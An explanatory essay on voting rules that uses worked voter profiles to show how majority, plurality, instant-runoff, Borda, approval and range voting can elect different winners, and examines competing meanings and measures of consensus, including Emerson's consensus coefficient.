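# Majority Voting and Multi-Option Preferential Voting: Different Winners, Consensus and Legitimacy

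## The voting rules and the three questions about them

A voting rule turns a group's ballots into a decision. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, philosophy, political science and mathematics, studies how these rules work. One of its oldest findings is that, with three or more options, two reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same voters' preferences.

Under majority voting, an option wins if more than half the voters support it. Multi-option preferential voting combines voters' opinions of several options, usually expressed as rankings. Peter Emerson, who runs the de Borda Institute, a Northern Irish think-tank, has campaigned for preferential voting for decades, mostly with divided societies in mind. In *Majority voting can be a catalyst for populism*, the political scientist Iain McLean summarises Emerson's main idea as seeking consensus rather than majority.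 McLean shares that aim but doubts Emerson's way of pursuing it.

### Why "let the majority decide" is not yet a procedure

Take a village council of eleven with money for one project: a playground (A), a footpath (B) or a community garden (C). The members' preferences are:

- 5 members rank A, B, C
- 4 members rank B, C, A
- 2 members rank C, A, B

A list like this one, which gives every voter's ranking of the options, is called a profile. We assume for now that everyone votes sincerely. The chair announces that the majority will decide, but no project is the favourite of six members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that "supported by more than 50 percent" can mean several things when there are more than two candidates.

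The chair could hold a yes/no vote on each project. If members vote yes only to their favourite, all three projects fail, by 5–6, 4–7 and 2–9. If they vote yes to every project except their last choice, all three pass, by 7–4, 9–2 and 6–5. In both cases, the council still has not chosen between them.

Or the chair could put the projects to the vote in pairs, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining project. A beats B by 7–4, B beats C by 9–2, and C beats A by 6–5. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever project the chair holds back until the last vote wins. The order of votes can even elect a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, three voters rank four candidates BDCA, ABDC and CABD, so they all prefer B to D. But if a moderator puts A against B, then the winner against C, then that winner against D, D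 wins, with each vote decided by two to one.

In the simplest method, each member marks one option. A then wins with five of the eleven marks, although six members prefer C to A. This is plurality voting, but people often call it majority voting, even in some research. Similarly, elections to the UK Parliament, in which the leading candidate in each district wins, are usually called "majoritarian", but McLean thinks "pluralitarian" would be better.

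### The rules

The table defines each rule by its ballot and its count, and applies it to the eleven councillors.

| Rule | What the voter writes | How the count works | Among the eleven councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes or no to one proposal, or a choice between two options | More than half wins | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Plurality voting | One mark | The most marks wins, even with less than half | A wins: A 5, B 4, C 2 |
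| Instant-runoff voting | A ranking | The option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice, until one option has a majority of the ballots still counting | C drops out, its 2 ballots pass to A, and A beats B 7–4 |
| Borda count | A ranking of all m options | A first place earns m−1 points, a second m−2, a last place 0; the highest total wins | B wins: B 13, A 12, C 8 |
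| Modified Borda count | A ranking of as many options as the voter likes | A ballot that ranks k options gives the first k points, the next k−1, and so on down to 1; the highest total wins | With full rankings B wins: B 24, A 23, C 19 |
| Approval voting | A mark beside every acceptable option | The most marks wins | If everyone marks their top two, B wins: B 9, A 7, C 6 |
| Range voting | A score for every option on a fixed scale, here 0 to 10 | The highest total wins | If first choices get 10, second choices 8 and last choices 0, B wins: B 80, A 66, C 52 |

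Plurality voting is also called first past the post, and range voting is also called score voting. Instant-runoff voting is also called the Hare rule, the alternative vote or ranked-choice voting.

The last two rows depend on assumptions beyond the profile, because a ranking does not show which options a voter finds acceptable or how far the second choice falls behind the first. If every councillor approves only their favourite, approval voting elects A. If second choices are worth 2 out of 10 instead of 8, range voting also elects A, by 54 to 50.

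The modified Borda count was devised to deal with ballots that rank only some of the options. Emerson (2013), in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, argues that if a first preference earns full points however few options the voter ranks, voters have an incentive to rank only one. If everyone does so, the Borda count becomes a plurality vote. In the council example, suppose A's five supporters rank only A. With full points for a lone first preference, A rises from second place to first, with 12 points against 8 each for B and C. Under the modified count, each of those five ballots gives A a single point, and A finishes last with 13 points against 14 each for B and C. McLean, who describes the modified count on a scale one point lower, calls it a distinct improvement for this reason. He also notes that it loses a property of Borda's own count, in which an option's total equals the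 number of votes it would collect across all its head-to-head contests (B's 13 points are its 4 votes against A plus its 9 against C).

Voting rules can also be judged by whether they elect the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. The council has no Condorcet winner because its head-to-head results form a circle. When one exists, some rules always elect it, but plurality, instant-runoff and Borda may not. A compromise option is defined more loosely, as one that most voters rank fairly high, even if few rank it first. B is a compromise option because nine of the eleven members rank it first or second.

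### Where the disagreement starts

With only two options, the rules give the same result if voters are sincere and each marks one option or ranks one above the other. Without the garden on the council's list, the playground beats the footpath 7–4 by majority vote. Plurality gives the same result because, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) states formally, it reduces to simple majority when there are two alternatives. Instant-runoff does too, since there is no project to eliminate. The Borda count gives one point for a first place and none for a second, so it also comes to 7–4, and approval voting matches if each member marks only the project they prefer.

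Range voting needs a stricter condition, that every voter gives one option the top score and the other the bottom score. If the seven score the playground 6 and the footpath 5, while the four score the footpath 10 and the playground 0, the footpath wins by 75 to 42. Apart from this exception, the two-option case is among the most settled parts of the subject, and Kenneth May's 1952 theorem singles out majority rule for it.

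When the garden is added back as an option, members still prefer the playground to the footpath by 7–4. But the Borda count now puts the footpath ahead, 13 to 12, because all five members who rank the playground first rank the footpath second, while the four who prefer the footpath to the playground rank the playground last. The two sides disagree about whether this extra information should count.

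### The ballot and the count

People who argue for preferential voting often conflate two distinctions. The first is between ballots that take a single mark and ballots that record a voter's opinion of several options. The second is between counting rules that guarantee victory to any option that more than half the voters put first and rules that let broad support outweigh such a majority.

Instant-runoff voting causes most of the confusion because voters rank the options, as they do in the Borda count. But under instant-runoff, an option that a majority ranks first wins at once, and no lower rankings are counted. The Borda count can produce a different winner from the same ballots. In an example from Moravian University's teaching page *Borda count*, 51 percent of voters rank Seattle first, but Seattle loses, and Tacoma is the likely best compromise location. Instant-runoff therefore belongs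 with plurality and head-to-head majority votes, where the majority's favourite always wins. That favourite can lose under Borda, modified Borda, approval and range voting.

Not all textbooks draw the line there. Texas Politics' *Voting Procedures Briefly Explained* separates "majoritarian" methods (simple majority and the Condorcet method) from "positional" ones, and it counts plurality as positional, along with approval voting and the Borda count. This is arithmetically fair, since plurality gives one point for a first place and none for any other, but it is a poor guide to which options do well. McLean's account is more useful on that point. He argues that a candidate with support across several ethnic or religious groups will tend to do better under Borda than under plurality, while a candidate who excites one base at everyone else's expense will do better under plurality if the base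 is big enough. He also expects approval voting to favour compromise candidates.

### A short history

Both ways of counting date from the Middle Ages. Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan missionary and writer, proposed electing church officials by comparing candidates in pairs. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, print a text of his in which the winner of each comparison gets a dot and the person with the most dots takes office. In 1433–34 the German churchman Nicholas of Cusa designed a points system, now called the Borda count, for choosing the king of the Romans. With ten candidates, each elector scores them from 1 for the least suitable to 10 for the best, and the highest total wins. Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto (2008), in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform*, include the Latin with a translation. Nicholas knew one of Llull's texts, and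 McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, think he rejected its method on purpose. On their reading, Llull wanted to pool fallible human judgments about God's will, while Nicholas was dealing with electors who had rival territorial interests. Political scientists overlooked both men until recently. The study of voting began again in Paris, where Jean-Charles de Borda took his idea to the Academy of Sciences in 1770 and published it in 1784. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, explains that Borda wanted to refute the common belief that the most first-place votes always indicate the electorate's wish. A year later the Marquis de Condorcet published a treatise in favour of pairwise majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it also contains his discovery that majority preferences can form a cycle. McLean regards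 the Borda and Condorcet rules as the only defensible extensions of majority rule beyond two options, but adds that unfortunately they do not always produce the same winner.

### Three questions, and four meanings of consensus

Comparing these rules raises three questions: which option wins, how much consensus the result reflects, and whether people accept it. The winner can be calculated from the ballots. The amount of consensus depends on how consensus is defined, and judging acceptance requires evidence about people. Showing that the Borda count elects a different option from plurality does not show that the option enjoys more consensus, let alone that the losers will accept the result.

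The word "consensus" has at least four meanings in these debates. In the oldest and strictest sense, a group talks until everyone agrees. The closest voting rule is unanimity, under which a single voter can block a proposal. The Academy's commentary on Borda, in *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*, reports his remark that Polish law required unanimity to elect a king. Milder versions of consensus require the consent of each main group. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, a motion may need support from both unionist and nationalist representatives if thirty members sign a "petition of concern".

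Consensus can also mean an outcome that most people find acceptable. People who describe the Borda count as "consensus-based", as the Moravian page says they sometimes do, are using the word in this sense. Emerson's circle also tries to measure this kind of consensus. At a 2023 seminar at Queen's University Belfast about a future border poll, participants ranked seven options under the modified Borda count. Electowiki's *Borda count* reports each option's "consensus coefficient", which is its total as a share of the largest total it could have received.

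Requiring consent can conflict with finding a widely acceptable outcome. In 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted for same-sex marriage at the fifth attempt, but the largest party raised a petition of concern against it. McLean reports that a majority of the public supported the change in both parts of Ireland. The Assembly later collapsed over other matters, and Westminster legislated instead. McLean judges that without the collapse, the petition would have blocked the change indefinitely.

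A third usage refers to how similar the voters' rankings are to one another. This similarity is a property of the profile, so it exists before anyone counts a ballot and does not depend on the outcome. It is low in the village council, which has three camps, because any two members from different camps put two of the three pairs of projects in opposite order. Discussion might bring the rankings closer together, but applying a different voting rule to the same rankings cannot.

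Finally, people say there is consensus when the losing side is willing to live with the result. This is close to what political scientists mean by legitimacy, and ballots are weak evidence of it. If the council adopts the footpath, two members get their last choice. Whether they help build it may depend on how much they wanted the garden, whether they thought the vote was fair and whether anyone listened to them beforehand. The only way to find out is to ask them or watch what they do.

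## Worked examples: how the same preferences produce different winners

The village council had no option that could beat both of the others, but voting rules can disagree even when there is one. Suppose 100 voters choose between A, B and C and vote sincerely:

- 40 rank A, C, B
- 35 rank B, C, A
- 25 rank C, B, A

If the chair puts each option to a yes/no vote and people vote yes only to their favourite, all three options fail, A by 60–40, B by 65–35 and C by 75–25. Plurality elects A with 40 votes, although the other 60 voters all rank A last. Under instant-runoff, C is eliminated because it has the fewest first preferences. Its 25 ballots pass to B, which beats A 60–40. A second round of voting between A and B would also elect B.

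Yet C would have beaten A by 60–40 and B by 65–35 in head-to-head contests, so C is the Condorcet winner. C also wins the Borda count with 125 points, against 95 for B and 80 for A. C's 25 first places earn 50 points and its 75 second places earn 75. If all voters approve their top two options, C gets 100 approvals, B 60 and A 40.

A wins under plurality but would lose to either of the others head-to-head. Felsenthal (2010) calls electing such an option the Condorcet loser paradox, or Borda paradox. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda described 21 electors, of whom eight voted for A, seven for B and six for C. All 13 who did not vote for A ranked it last. He compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either. Two centuries later, in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1985) made the same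 criticism of plurality, using an example of 15 voters with the three rankings above.

### A majority's favourite that loses

In the next example, one option has an outright majority:

- 51 rank A, B, C
- 49 rank B, C, A

Suppose 51 voters rank the options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A wins a yes/no vote 51–49. It also wins under plurality and under instant-runoff, where no elimination is needed, and it beats both B and C by 51–49. But B wins the Borda count with 149 points to A's 102 and C's 49. B also wins if everyone approves their top two options, with 100 approvals to A's 51 and C's 49. Felsenthal calls the defeat of a majority's first choice the absolute majority paradox.

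B wins the Borda count because A's supporters rank B second while B's supporters rank A last. If B's 49 supporters had ranked A second, A would have won by 151 to 149. So a majority's favourite loses under Borda only when the minority ranks it low enough and the majority ranks the minority's favourite high enough.

Borda worked out how large a majority must be to rule this out. In the worst case for A, its supporters all rank the same rival second, and everyone else ranks that rival first and A last, as in the 51-49 example. If a share *x* of the voters rank A first, A averages 2*x* points per voter and the rival averages *x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 − *x*. A is ahead only if 2*x* > 2 − *x*, so *x* must exceed two-thirds. With 100 voters, 66 supporters would still lose by 132 points to 134, and 67 would win by 134 to 133. For *m* options the threshold is (*m* − 1)/*m*, so with four options a favourite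 needs more than three-quarters of the first places to be certain of winning. Borda offered this as a measure of how far people could trust a plurality vote, but it also shows how large a majority the Borda count may overrule, which matters to anyone who thinks a majority is entitled to its favourite.

### What each count leaves out

Plurality counts only first choices, so voters' lower rankings can change without affecting the result. *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller, 1997) gives an example in which 46 voters rank Labour, Liberal, Conservative; 20 rank Liberal, Conservative, Labour; and 34 rank Conservative, Liberal, Labour. Labour wins under plurality, but the Liberal is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. If the 34 Conservative voters swap their second and third choices, Labour still wins under plurality because first choices are unchanged. But Labour now beats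 the Liberal 80–20 head to head and becomes the Borda winner, and the three head-to-head results form a cycle.

Instant-runoff collects full rankings but counts a voter's lower preference only after every option the voter ranked above it has been eliminated. In the 40-35-25 example, 75 voters rank C second, but those second preferences are never counted because C is eliminated first. Only the second preferences of C's own 25 supporters affect the result.

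Every head-to-head contest uses every ballot, but Condorcet's rule considers only who won each contest and ignores the margin. Grossi makes the same point about Copeland's rule, which scores each option by its wins minus its losses. In the 51–49 example, A's win over B counts as much as B's 100–0 win over C.

The Borda count, as the council example showed, adds up the votes from those contests. To see why, take one ballot that ranks *m* options. The option in *k*th place has *m* − *k* options below it, so this voter would support it in *m* − *k* head-to-head contests. With points running from *m* − 1 down to 0, a *k*th place also earns *m* − *k* points. The two numbers match on every ballot, so they match in total:

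| Option | 40-35-25 example | 51-49 example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 against B + 40 against C = 80 | 51 against B + 51 against C = 102 |
| B | 60 against A + 35 against C = 95 | 49 against A + 100 against C = 149 |
| C | 60 against A + 65 against B = 125 | 49 against A + 0 against B = 49 |

Borda proved this for three candidates and said it held for more. He preferred rankings for practical reasons, since separate contests between ten candidates would take 45 votes. Barnett suggests Borda may have described the head-to-head version to win over doubters, because nobody disputes the result of a vote between two candidates.

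This identity limits how far the Borda and Condorcet rules can disagree. The average Borda score is half the votes cast in an option's contests, or 100 points in both examples. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so its score is above average and it cannot finish last. An option that loses every contest scores below average and cannot finish first. Saari and Van Newenhizen report that the Borda count is the only rule with a fixed scale of points that guarantees both results.

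Adding up the points also loses information, since B's total of 149 does not show that B lost to A head-to-head. The points also treat the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third. Borda defended this by arguing that a voter's second choice could lie anywhere between the first and the third, so there is no reason to place it nearer to either. That argument is reasonable when the ranking is all anyone knows, but weaker when there is other evidence, for instance that A's 51 supporters think B is nearly as bad as C.

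### The chair who wanted a green door

If there is a Condorcet winner and people vote sincerely, it wins a series of head-to-head votes whatever order they are held in. In the 40-35-25 example, C would win whichever pair the chair called first. If there is no Condorcet winner, the order can decide the result, as it did in the village council.

Emerson (2026), in *Democracy is for everybody, not just a majority*, illustrates this with a community group in north Belfast that has to choose a colour for its new door. The numbers are those of the village council:

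- 5 members rank red, white, blue
- 4 members rank white, blue, red
- 2 members rank blue, red, white

The majorities therefore form the same cycle: red beats white, white beats blue and blue beats red. Meetings commonly handle two rival amendments by choosing between them first and then putting the winner against the original motion. With these preferences, the original motion always wins, whichever colour it is, because it enters last.

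Emerson's chair wants none of these colours and suggests green as a compromise. The first five members rank green last, the next four rank it third, just above red, and the last two rank it second, just below blue. All eleven therefore prefer blue to green. The chair first calls a vote between white and blue, which white wins. Red then beats white, and green beats red 6–5.

The trick requires complete control of the order. Of the twelve possible sequences for four colours, only this one elects green, while five elect white, three elect red and three elect blue. Many bodies also do not let the chair choose the order. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, explains that parliaments vote under an agenda that specifies it. But when majorities form a cycle, a fixed order still determines the winner, for reasons unrelated to what the members want.

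Emerson also says that if an option the chair dislikes has majority support, the chair can suggest more colours, split the majority and still win. That works only if some of the majority like a new colour better, so that the original option no longer beats every other option in pairwise comparisons.

His remedy is the modified Borda count, which does not require a series of votes in a set order. If all eleven voters rank every option, white gets 33 points, blue 30, red 28 and green 19. Plurality and instant-runoff both elect red. Seven of the eleven prefer red to white, but white is still a defensible choice because, in a cycle, a majority always prefers some other option to the winner.

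The Borda count, however, depends on which options are listed. Before the chair suggested green, blue came last, four points behind red. Adding green lifts blue above red, because blue gets eleven votes against green and red gets only five. If the chair had listed three shades of green, and each member had ranked them together in green's place, blue would have beaten white by 41 to 40 on the standard Borda scale. Procaccia and Singh (2026), in their Harvard lecture notes *Voting Rules*, call options that every voter ranks side by side "clones", and show that deleting one can change the winner under both Borda and plurality. Emerson's remedy removes the chair's power over the order of votes, but whoever draws up the list keeps some influence.

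### Changing the points

Plurality, the Borda count and a rule that makes everyone mark exactly two options all give a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. If a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, such rules with three options differ only in *s*, the value of a second place. Plurality has an *s* of 0, Borda ½ and the two-mark rule 1.

In the 40-35-25 example, A gets 40 points, B gets 35 + 25*s* and C gets 25 + 75*s*. At *s* = 0.2, all three have 40. The order is A, B, C below that value and C, B, A above it. No scale of points elects B, which can win only if C is eliminated. In the 51-49 example, A gets 51 and B gets 49 + 51*s*, so B leads once *s* exceeds 2/51, or about 0.04. Both Borda winners would therefore be the same if a second place were worth any amount above a fifth of a first, rather than exactly half.

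Other profiles are much more sensitive. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives this one for eleven voters:

- 3 rank A, B, C
- 2 rank A, C, B
- 2 rank B, C, A
- 4 rank C, B, A

A gets 5 points, B gets 2 + 7*s* and C gets 4 + 4*s*. A wins if *s* is below ¼, C wins between ¼ and ⅔, and B wins above ⅔. Changing the scale can produce four different rankings without ties, which Saari proved is the maximum for any three-candidate profile. For *n* candidates, the maximum is (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)!, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. That makes 18 rankings for four candidates and 3,265,920 for ten. An earlier paper, *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999), gives a figure of over 84 million for ten candidates but does not limit it to rankings without ties. In some profiles with four or more candidates, every candidate can finish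 in every position, from first to last, depending on the scale.

Colgate University's *Profile or Procedure* gives an example with only nine voters in which each of four candidates wins under a different voting rule. Two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D; two rank them A, D, C, B; two rank them C, B, D, A; and three rank them D, B, C, A. If each voter marks one candidate, A wins with 4 votes. If each marks two, B wins with 7, and if each marks three, C wins with 9. D wins under the Borda count with 15 points.

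Changing the points cannot always make a given candidate win. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* also contains a profile of 114 voters in which A beats both B and C by 58–56 but does not win under any points scale. A gets 33 + 50*s* points and B gets 39 + 50*s*, so B is six points ahead of A whatever *s* is. C wins under plurality with 42, and B wins the Borda count. *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2019) sets out a procedure that starts from the profile and looks for points that would make a particular candidate win.

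The range widens again when the comparison includes rules that do not use points. Procaccia and Singh end their lecture with 100 voters and five options:

- 33 rank A, B, C, D, E
- 16 rank B, D, C, E, A
- 3 rank C, D, B, A, E
- 8 rank C, E, B, D, A
- 18 rank D, E, C, B, A
- 22 rank E, C, B, D, A

Plurality elects A. The Borda count elects B, by 247 points to C's 244. C is the Condorcet winner, though it beats B only 51–49. Instant-runoff elects D. E wins a two-round election, because it comes second to A in the first round and beats A 64–36 in the second.

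Saari argues that such conflicting outcomes cannot all express the will of the voters, and he favours the Borda count. His theorem about the number of rankings shows that the ballots alone do not settle the winner, so any rule, including the Borda count, needs a separate justification. The theorem also describes what can happen in specially constructed profiles, not how often real elections split this way.

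### Why approval voting has no single result for a profile

Whoever designs an election with a points rule decides how many points each rank earns before anyone votes. Approval voting lets voters choose how far down their own rankings to approve, so the winner depends on how many options each voter approves.

In the 40-35-25 example, A wins with 40 approvals if everyone approves only their favourite. If C's 25 supporters also approve B, B wins with 60. If instead 16 of the 75 voters who rank C second also approve C, C wins with 41 approvals to A's 40 and B's 35. The voters are sincere in all three cases, in the sense that nobody approves an option while leaving out one they like better.

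Some profiles allow fewer possible winners. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, give a test for whether an option X can win or share first place. In the best case for X, voters who rank it last approve only their favourite, and all the others approve X and everything they prefer to it. X therefore cannot win or share first place if, for some rival Y, the voters who rank Y first and X last outnumber those who prefer X to Y. In the 51-49 example, this excludes C, since 51 voters rank A first and C last and only 49 prefer C to A. Either A or B can win. A wins if its supporters approve nothing else, but B overtakes it if at least three of them also approve B.

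Saari and Van Newenhizen reject approval voting because of this openness. They call its outcomes random and consider it worse than plurality. Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* that the openness is a virtue, because it lets the result reflect how strongly voters feel about the candidates. Brams and Sanver develop that defence. A ranking cannot distinguish a voter who finds only their first choice acceptable from one who could accept anyone but their last, and they think the result should depend on that difference. They acknowledge an awkward consequence, using nine voters who hold the same three rankings as in the 40-35-25 example. One candidate wins under Condorcet, Borda and instant-runoff and is nobody's last choice, yet approval voting can elect either of the others.

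The defence is more convincing about the word "random", because two electorates with identical rankings can still disagree about which options are tolerable, in which case their opinions differ. The criticism would hold if voters drew the line between tolerable and intolerable options arbitrarily, or by guessing what others would do, which is a form of strategic voting.

*The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (Saari and Van Newenhizen, 1988) extends the criticism of approval voting to any system that lets voters leave their rankings incomplete, including the modified Borda count. With full rankings, the modified Borda count elects C in the 40-35-25 example by 225 points to B's 195 and A's 180. If everyone ranks only their favourite, each ballot is worth one point and A wins with 40. If B's 35 supporters rank all three options and everyone else ranks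 one, B wins with 105 points to C's 95 and A's 75. The winner can therefore be predicted from voters' preferences only to the extent that the extra points for complete ballots persuade voters to rank every option.

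## Measures of consensus and the rule that fits each

In the 51-49 example, both camps can claim that their favourite is the consensus choice, because more than half the voters put A first and nobody puts B last. Ordinary usage allows both claims. *Consensus perspectives* quotes a dictionary that defines consensus as unanimity and also as "the judgement arrived at by most of those concerned". Different measures of consensus favour different voting rules.

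### Distance from unanimity

If every voter ranks the same option first, that option is the consensus on almost any definition. When voters disagree, we can work out how much their ballots would have to change for everyone to rank a given option first, and elect the option that needs the least change. Which option wins depends on what we count as one change.

Distance from unanimity can be measured by counting the swaps of neighbouring options needed to put an option first on every ballot. B is first on 49 ballots and second on the other 51, so it needs 51 swaps. A is last on 49 ballots and needs two swaps on each, or 98 in total. C needs 151. By this measure, B is closest to unanimity.

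The option that needs the fewest swaps is always the Borda winner. An option in *k*th place needs *k* − 1 swaps to reach the top and earns *m* − *k* Borda points, and the two numbers add up to *m* − 1 whatever its place. For *n* voters, Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*, give the relation as:

Borda total = *n*(*m* − 1) − swaps needed

For B, that is 200 − 51 = 149.

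Another measure counts the voters who would have to change their first choice, instead of counting swaps. Making an option everyone's first choice would require 49 voters to change for A, 51 for B and 100 for C. A is now the closest to unanimity, and in general the closest option by this measure is the plurality winner. Grossi presents the two results as theorems with the same target, unanimity about first place, but different distances. Under the plurality distance, a voter who ranks an option second is as far from agreement as one who ranks it last.

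Other points scales give different weights to a change in ranking. If a second place is worth a share *s* of a first place, raising an option from second to first counts as 1 − *s*, and raising it from last to first counts as 1. Unanimity on B then requires a total change of 51(1 − *s*), and unanimity on A requires 49. B requires less change once *s* exceeds 2/51, which is also the threshold at which B overtakes A on points.

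One way to choose a unit is to think about why voters differ. Hadjibeyli and Wilson note that the number of changed ballots can be interpreted in terms of bribery, while swaps are related to models of voter error. Grossi works through one such model, in which one option really is the best and each voter, independently, is half as likely to rank it second as first, half as likely again to rank it third, and so on. The chance of seeing a given set of ballots is then proportional to 2 raised to the power of the best option's Borda total, so the Borda winner is the most likely to be the best. B leads A by 47 points, so B would be 2⁴⁷ times as likely as A to be the best. This is a good argument for Borda if the voters are, say, doctors comparing diagnoses, but a weak one if A's and B's supporters simply want different things.

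### Agreement on a whole ranking, or on a Condorcet winner

Voters who all rank the same option first may still disagree about the rest. The Kemeny rule uses a stricter definition of consensus, in which all voters have the same complete ranking. It finds the ranking that would require the fewest swaps of neighbouring options, totalled across all ballots, for every voter to agree on it, and elects the option at the top.

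Requiring identical ballots changes the winner of the 51-49 example, even though the unit is still a swap. Putting B first on every ballot takes 51 swaps, but leaves 51 ballots reading B, A, C and 49 reading B, C, A. Making them identical takes at least 49 more swaps, or 100 in total. Putting A first takes 98 swaps and leaves every ballot reading A, B, C, so A wins. The Kemeny rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because moving that option up past the one directly above it brings the ranking into line with a majority.

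Kemeny can also be justified in terms of voters' errors. Grossi shows that it finds the ranking most likely to be correct if voters judge each pair of options separately and have the same better-than-even chance of getting each pair right. So two plausible models of honest mistakes also disagree about A and B.

The Dodgson rule, devised by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), has a looser target, a profile with a Condorcet winner. It elects the option that needs the fewest swaps to beat every other option head to head. In the 51-49 example, A needs none and B needs only two, because B would win if two of A's supporters swapped A and B. In the village council, where the majorities form a cycle, the playground needs one swap, the footpath two and the garden four. The rule therefore elects the playground, although the footpath is the Borda winner and needs the fewest swaps to become everyone's first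 choice.

### Why nearly every rule finds some "nearest consensus"

Theorists call this general method distance rationalization. It requires a set of profiles that count as consensus, each with an agreed winner, and a measure of distance between profiles. The rule elects the winner of the consensus profile nearest to the actual one.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson prove that a rule fits this description, for some choice of consensus and distance, exactly when every option that can win or tie for first place can also win outright in some profile. Almost every rule in use meets this condition. To show that such a rule fits, they count a profile as a consensus whenever the rule gives it a single winner, and they set the distance between two different profiles at 1 if one has a single winner that also wins or ties in the other, and at 2 otherwise. A profile with tied winners is then at distance 1 from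 the consensus profiles of those winners and at distance 2 from all other consensus profiles, so the method reproduces the rule.

The construction is circular, because the distance comes from the rule it is meant to justify. Fixing the target at unanimity does not help much. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) points out that almost any rule that respects unanimous votes still qualifies as finding the nearest consensus if the distance compares the sets of winners instead of the ballots. That description is therefore informative only when someone can defend the target and the distance without mentioning the rule.

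Some rules fail that stricter standard. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) treats unanimity, Condorcet winners and swaps as natural ingredients, and reports that the single transferable vote, whose one-winner form is instant-runoff, has no natural rationalization. This counts against calling instant-runoff a consensus rule, at least in this sense, although its supporters may have other reasons to want it.

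### Emerson's consensus coefficient

Emerson defines the best compromise as the option with the highest average preference, and his consensus coefficient puts a number on it. With *n* voters and *m* options, the largest possible total is *n* × *m*, which gives:

consensus coefficient = modified Borda total ÷ (*n* × *m*)

In the 51-49 example, B scores 249/300, or 0.83, A scores 0.67 and C scores 0.50. Every option's score is divided by the same number, so the modified Borda winner always has the highest coefficient. The modified Borda count therefore maximises this kind of consensus by definition, so the coefficient is not independent evidence for the rule.

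Its real use is as a threshold. In *Majority Rule* (2015), Emerson wants parliaments to write a minimum coefficient into their standing orders and to resume the debate if no option reaches it, or if the leading options score about the same. openDemocracy's *Consensus voting and conflict resolution*, also by Emerson, suggests labels for a five-option ballot, based on the winner's average place. Converted into coefficients, they are:

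- 0.9 to 1: the almost unanimous opinion
- 0.8 to 0.9: the common consensus
- 0.7 to 0.8: the best possible compromise
- barely above 0.6: too close to the average to count, so the debate resumes

The coefficient can range from 0 to 1, but if everyone ranks every option, the lowest possible value is 1/*m* and the average is (*m* + 1)/2*m*. With three options the average is 0.67, so A's score of 0.67 is almost exactly average, though it might look like fairly broad support.

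Ballots that rank only some of the options lower the coefficient. If 100 voters all ranked A and nothing else on a three-option ballot, A would have unanimous support but a coefficient of 0.33. In the results Electowiki gives for the Belfast seminar on the border poll, the last-placed of seven options scored 0.10. The minimum is 0.14 when everyone ranks all seven, so some participants must have left that option unranked.

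The list of options matters even more. Suppose someone adds seven options to the 51-49 example, and everybody ranks them below A, B and C. C now gets eight points out of ten from 51 voters and nine from the other 49, so its coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.85, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three. That is higher than B's score on the original ballot. A fixed threshold offers little protection if someone can pad the list with hopeless proposals.

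Emerson's safeguard is a team of neutral "consensors" who draw up the ballot. According to openDemocracy's *The Consensors* (2008), they accept any relevant proposal that respects an agreed norm, such as the UN's human rights charter, and combine proposals into complete policies of similar length. They also try to keep the "distance" between neighbouring options about equal, and everyone who made a proposal must be content with the final list. This would probably stop crude padding, but Emerson doesn't say how to measure the distance between two policies, so the coefficient still depends partly on the consensors' judgment.

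He also recommends that parliaments count the ballots by both the modified Borda count and the Condorcet rule, and resume debate if the winners differ. Under that procedure, B would not win the 51-49 example, despite its coefficient of 0.83, and the members would look for another option. This is more cautious than choosing the option with the highest coefficient, but it leaves open what happens if they find nothing better.

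### How many voters can accept the winner

An average does not show how opinions are spread. On a five-option ballot, an option that everybody ranks third has a coefficient of 0.6, and so does an option that half the voters rank first and the other half rank last. Other measures count the people on either side of a threshold.

The simplest measure is the share of voters who rank the winner last. In the 51-49 example, this share would be 49 percent if A won, 51 percent if C won and zero if B won. Under the rule that minimises it, each voter marks every option except their last choice, and the option with the most marks wins. This works well enough with three options, but with ten the rule counts a ninth place the same as a first.

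In *The Socially Acceptable Scoring Rule* (2018), Mahajne and Volij call an option socially acceptable if at least as many voters rank it in the top half of the ballot as in the bottom half. If the number of options is odd, the middle place counts for neither half. In the 40-35-25 example, only C passes. The plurality winner, A, is first for 40 voters and last for 60, and the instant-runoff winner, B, is first for 35 and last for 40.

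Only one points scale always elects a socially acceptable option. An option gains one point for each ballot that ranks it in the top half, loses one for each that ranks it in the bottom half, and gets nothing for a middle place. Every ballot adds as many points as it subtracts, so the options' totals sum to zero and the highest cannot be negative. With three options, this scale is equivalent to the Borda count.

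With more options, the two can differ. For example, 30 of 90 voters might rank X first among four options and the other 60 rank it third, with each of the three rivals last on 20 of those 60 ballots. X beats every rival 50–40, so it is the Condorcet winner. If the rivals are otherwise evenly matched, X also wins the Borda count, with 150 points to 130 for each rival. But X is not acceptable in this sense, because twice as many voters rank it in their bottom half as in their top half.

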